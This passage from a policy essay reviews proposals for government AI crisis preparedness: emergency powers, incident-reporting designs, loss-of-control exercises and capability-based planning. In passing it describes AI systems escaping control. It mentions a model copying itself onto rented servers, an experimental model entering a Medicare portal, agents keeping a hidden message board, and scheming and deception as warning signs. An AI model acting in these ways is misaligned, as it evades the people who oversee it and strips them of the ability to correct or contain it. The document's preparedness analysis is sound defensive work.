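The paper recommends that governments give the AI security institutes formal crisis roles, secure funding and staff close to political leaders. The institutes' international network could host rapid-response teams from allied countries, like those the World Health Organization uses in outbreaks. Each government would also prepare emergency powers to demand data quickly, restrict a system temporarily and contact other governments. These powers would take effect automatically under predefined conditions.

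Wilkinson and colleagues favour international agreements that diplomats draft early and keep ready. The Montreal Protocol's amendment on a group of refrigerant gases, for example, was fully drafted years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. A duty to notify other countries of AI incidents would suit this approach because most of its text could be modelled on the 1986 nuclear convention. The paper also points to direct lines between leaders, like the one Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis, because large international meetings move too slowly for an emergency.

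As a stopgap, outsiders could monitor AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm. This might catch a fault in a popular chatbot, but it would have missed the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal, because the public could not use that model.

### Two designs from 2024

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and adapted the way security researchers report software flaws. In their design, a developer, tester or whistleblower who finds a dangerous capability tells a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", the agencies, companies and others that can reduce the danger. A report of a threat to hundreds of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

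In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and repair the flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2026 disclosure of weaknesses in cryptography began in much the same way, but without an official coordinator.

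*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of information, including incidents, near-misses and planned training runs. Some of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. The paper proposes that governments receive commercial details about how a company trains and uses its models. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, and developers would have to contribute information to receive any.

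Neither design is meant for the first hours of an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deadlines but do not specify any, and Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open. Reports under either design could still be more useful than a fast alarm, because a government that learns of a capability months before anyone misuses it has time to repair what the capability threatens.

Parts of both designs now appear in the three states' reporting laws and in the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026. But both built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to send test results to the US government, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No federal agency has a legal mandate to collect reports of dangerous capabilities from every developer and pass them on. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that an office doing this would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to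 handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

### Preparing for a loss of control

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Rand researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection depended on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checking. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up channels for employees to disclose risks.

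The federal definition of a control incident has since given American companies and agencies a common term, but it does not specify when an incident becomes an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and deception by a model. It recommends that technical staff and executives agree on their responses before a model crosses a critical threshold. Such an agreement could have helped OpenAI in June, when its on-call staff found the agents' message board.

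Plans also need practice. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used three scenarios, including a loss of control, to examine whether the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a Rand exercise in which participants acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

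Developers could make such exercises more realistic. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a safety-engineering method for mapping who controls each part of a system and working out how their actions could lead to harm. The resulting "loss scenarios" describe chains of causes, which may include management as well as technical failures. Mylius suggests that companies share these scenarios with governments for use in response plans and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a crisis. A company can share them without admitting that anything has gone wrong, and officials learn what its engineers worry about.

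An exercise can also hide the information gap if the organisers give officials a full briefing at the start. A better test would put the company's staff in another room and make officials ask for each fact. The organisers could then record which questions the officials forgot to ask and how long the answers took.

### Planning without predicting the crisis

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments prepare for AI in the wrong order. They usually rank threats by likelihood and harm, then plan for the worst. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the virus, as they did with COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and experts disagree enormously about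 when advanced AI will arrive.

The paper proposes listing the capabilities a government would need in many different crises and preparing those useful in most of them. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented servers tomorrow, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency cut off the servers. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

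The method has three stages.

1. *Build a library of scenarios.* The pilot covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, the researchers choose three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This is meant to prevent a lopsided library. Of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American list of emergency capabilities, 12 involved terrorism.
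2. *Rate each capability in each scenario.* A capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which means cutting off a model that is in use. Raters decide whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
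3. *Apply a decision rule.* A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly and does no severe damage. A stricter rule counts only those in which it changes the course of the crisis.

The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two measures. Suppose a coordination office helps a little in nine scenarios out of ten, while a power to cut off models helps in four and is decisive in three of those. The office ranks first under the no-regret rule, which counts every scenario where a measure helps, but the cut-off power ranks first under the stricter rule, which counts only scenarios where a measure is decisive.

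The pilot's results were similar. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. But under the strict rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32 percent, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them could fail. Governments were also least able to improvise in loss-of-control scenarios. The researchers estimated the gap between what a crisis required and what a government could do without preparation at 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks.

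Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if the same capabilities come first under most rules, a government can start on them before it agrees on which threat is most likely or how much risk to accept. They suggest starting with two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which working relationships with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist.

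These steps are sensible, but the pilot is weak evidence for the wider conclusion. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, did the rating itself, and calls its rankings tentative. The high rank of "mobilising institutions" is not very informative, because a capability that broad would help in almost any emergency. The method also still relies partly on prediction, since someone had to choose the four classes of threat, and counting every scenario equally gives a far-fetched one as much weight as a plausible one. The finding about containment is more useful because it is specific. Cutting off computing power, models, deployments or infrastructure mattered most in the worst scenarios, and a government can check now whether it has the legal power to do each of these.

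A government can use the method to identify where it would depend on someone else to notice that an agent has escaped, and what it should be able to do once it is told. The method cannot detect the escape itself. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws are written on the assumption that whoever receives a company's report can trace, contain and repair the problem. This supports the rival explanation for poor responses, which is that governments lack the means to act on what they know.

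The rating procedure could also help test the claim about information asymmetry. Raters assume that a government uses a capability as soon as it knows it should and is able to. They could rate each scenario twice, once with a company's warning on the first day and once with a warning a month later, which the pilot did not do. The difference between the two ratings would be an estimate of how much the delay reduces effectiveness.

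### Objections to closer sharing

Leaks are the most obvious danger, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each government has a 2 percent chance of leaking a message, the chance that at least one will leak it is about 10 percent with five governments and about 45 percent with 30. It would therefore be sensible to send all of them the alarm and the server addresses, but give details of an unrepaired flaw only to those who can repair it. To protect commercial secrets, O'Brien and colleagues would keep a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of reports, and exempt trade secrets from public-records requests. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the company's name before other developers see a report, though they admit that readers may guess it. None of these measures would stop a security agency from keeping a flaw secret for its own use, as the NSA reportedly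 did with the flaw that WannaCry exploited.

*Too many reports* could make the serious ones easy to miss. The severity scale is the main protection, since only level 2 and 3 reports reach the duty officer. If ten developers each sent two of these a month, one would arrive about every 36 hours, which a small team could handle. O'Brien and colleagues recommend sorting reports by the action they call for, using labels such as "track", "attend" and "act", as CISA does with software flaws. They would also give known experts and companies an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue. This would save time but could push a report from an unknown victim down the list, and the Hugging Face case showed how useful a victim's evidence can be.

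*Officials may grow too close to companies* if they speak to the same few people every week, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope to work for them later. Kolt and colleagues want recipients with the independence to act impartially, and outside experts who see the same safety information and can notice when officials ignore it. Rotating the duty officers would help too. Companies may speak more freely to an office that cannot punish them, but such an office may be slow to challenge what it hears.

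Political misuse of emergency powers became a more serious concern after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026. A government with these powers and a direct line to every developer could put pressure on a company it disliked. To prevent this, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the powers should have defined triggers, limits set by courts, and strict transparency. An order could also lapse after three days unless a judge renewed it, and the government could be required to publish its reasons once the danger had passed. These safeguards would also make companies less afraid to report, but they depend on courts that can act quickly and a government that obeys the courts.

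*The institutes could lose their independence* if they became crisis authorities. Their technical judgements would have political consequences, and ministers might press them for convenient answers. Where testing is voluntary, as in the UK, a company might stop submitting models after an institute's advice led to a shutdown. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to protect the institutes' legitimacy and funding, and resolve rivalries with other agencies.

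Dividing the work would be safer, with the institute interpreting the company's messages and estimating the danger while the Cabinet Office or its equivalent decides what to shut down. A legal right to test models would keep a company from punishing the institute by withholding them. But a British law could not easily reach a model that an American company keeps in the United States.
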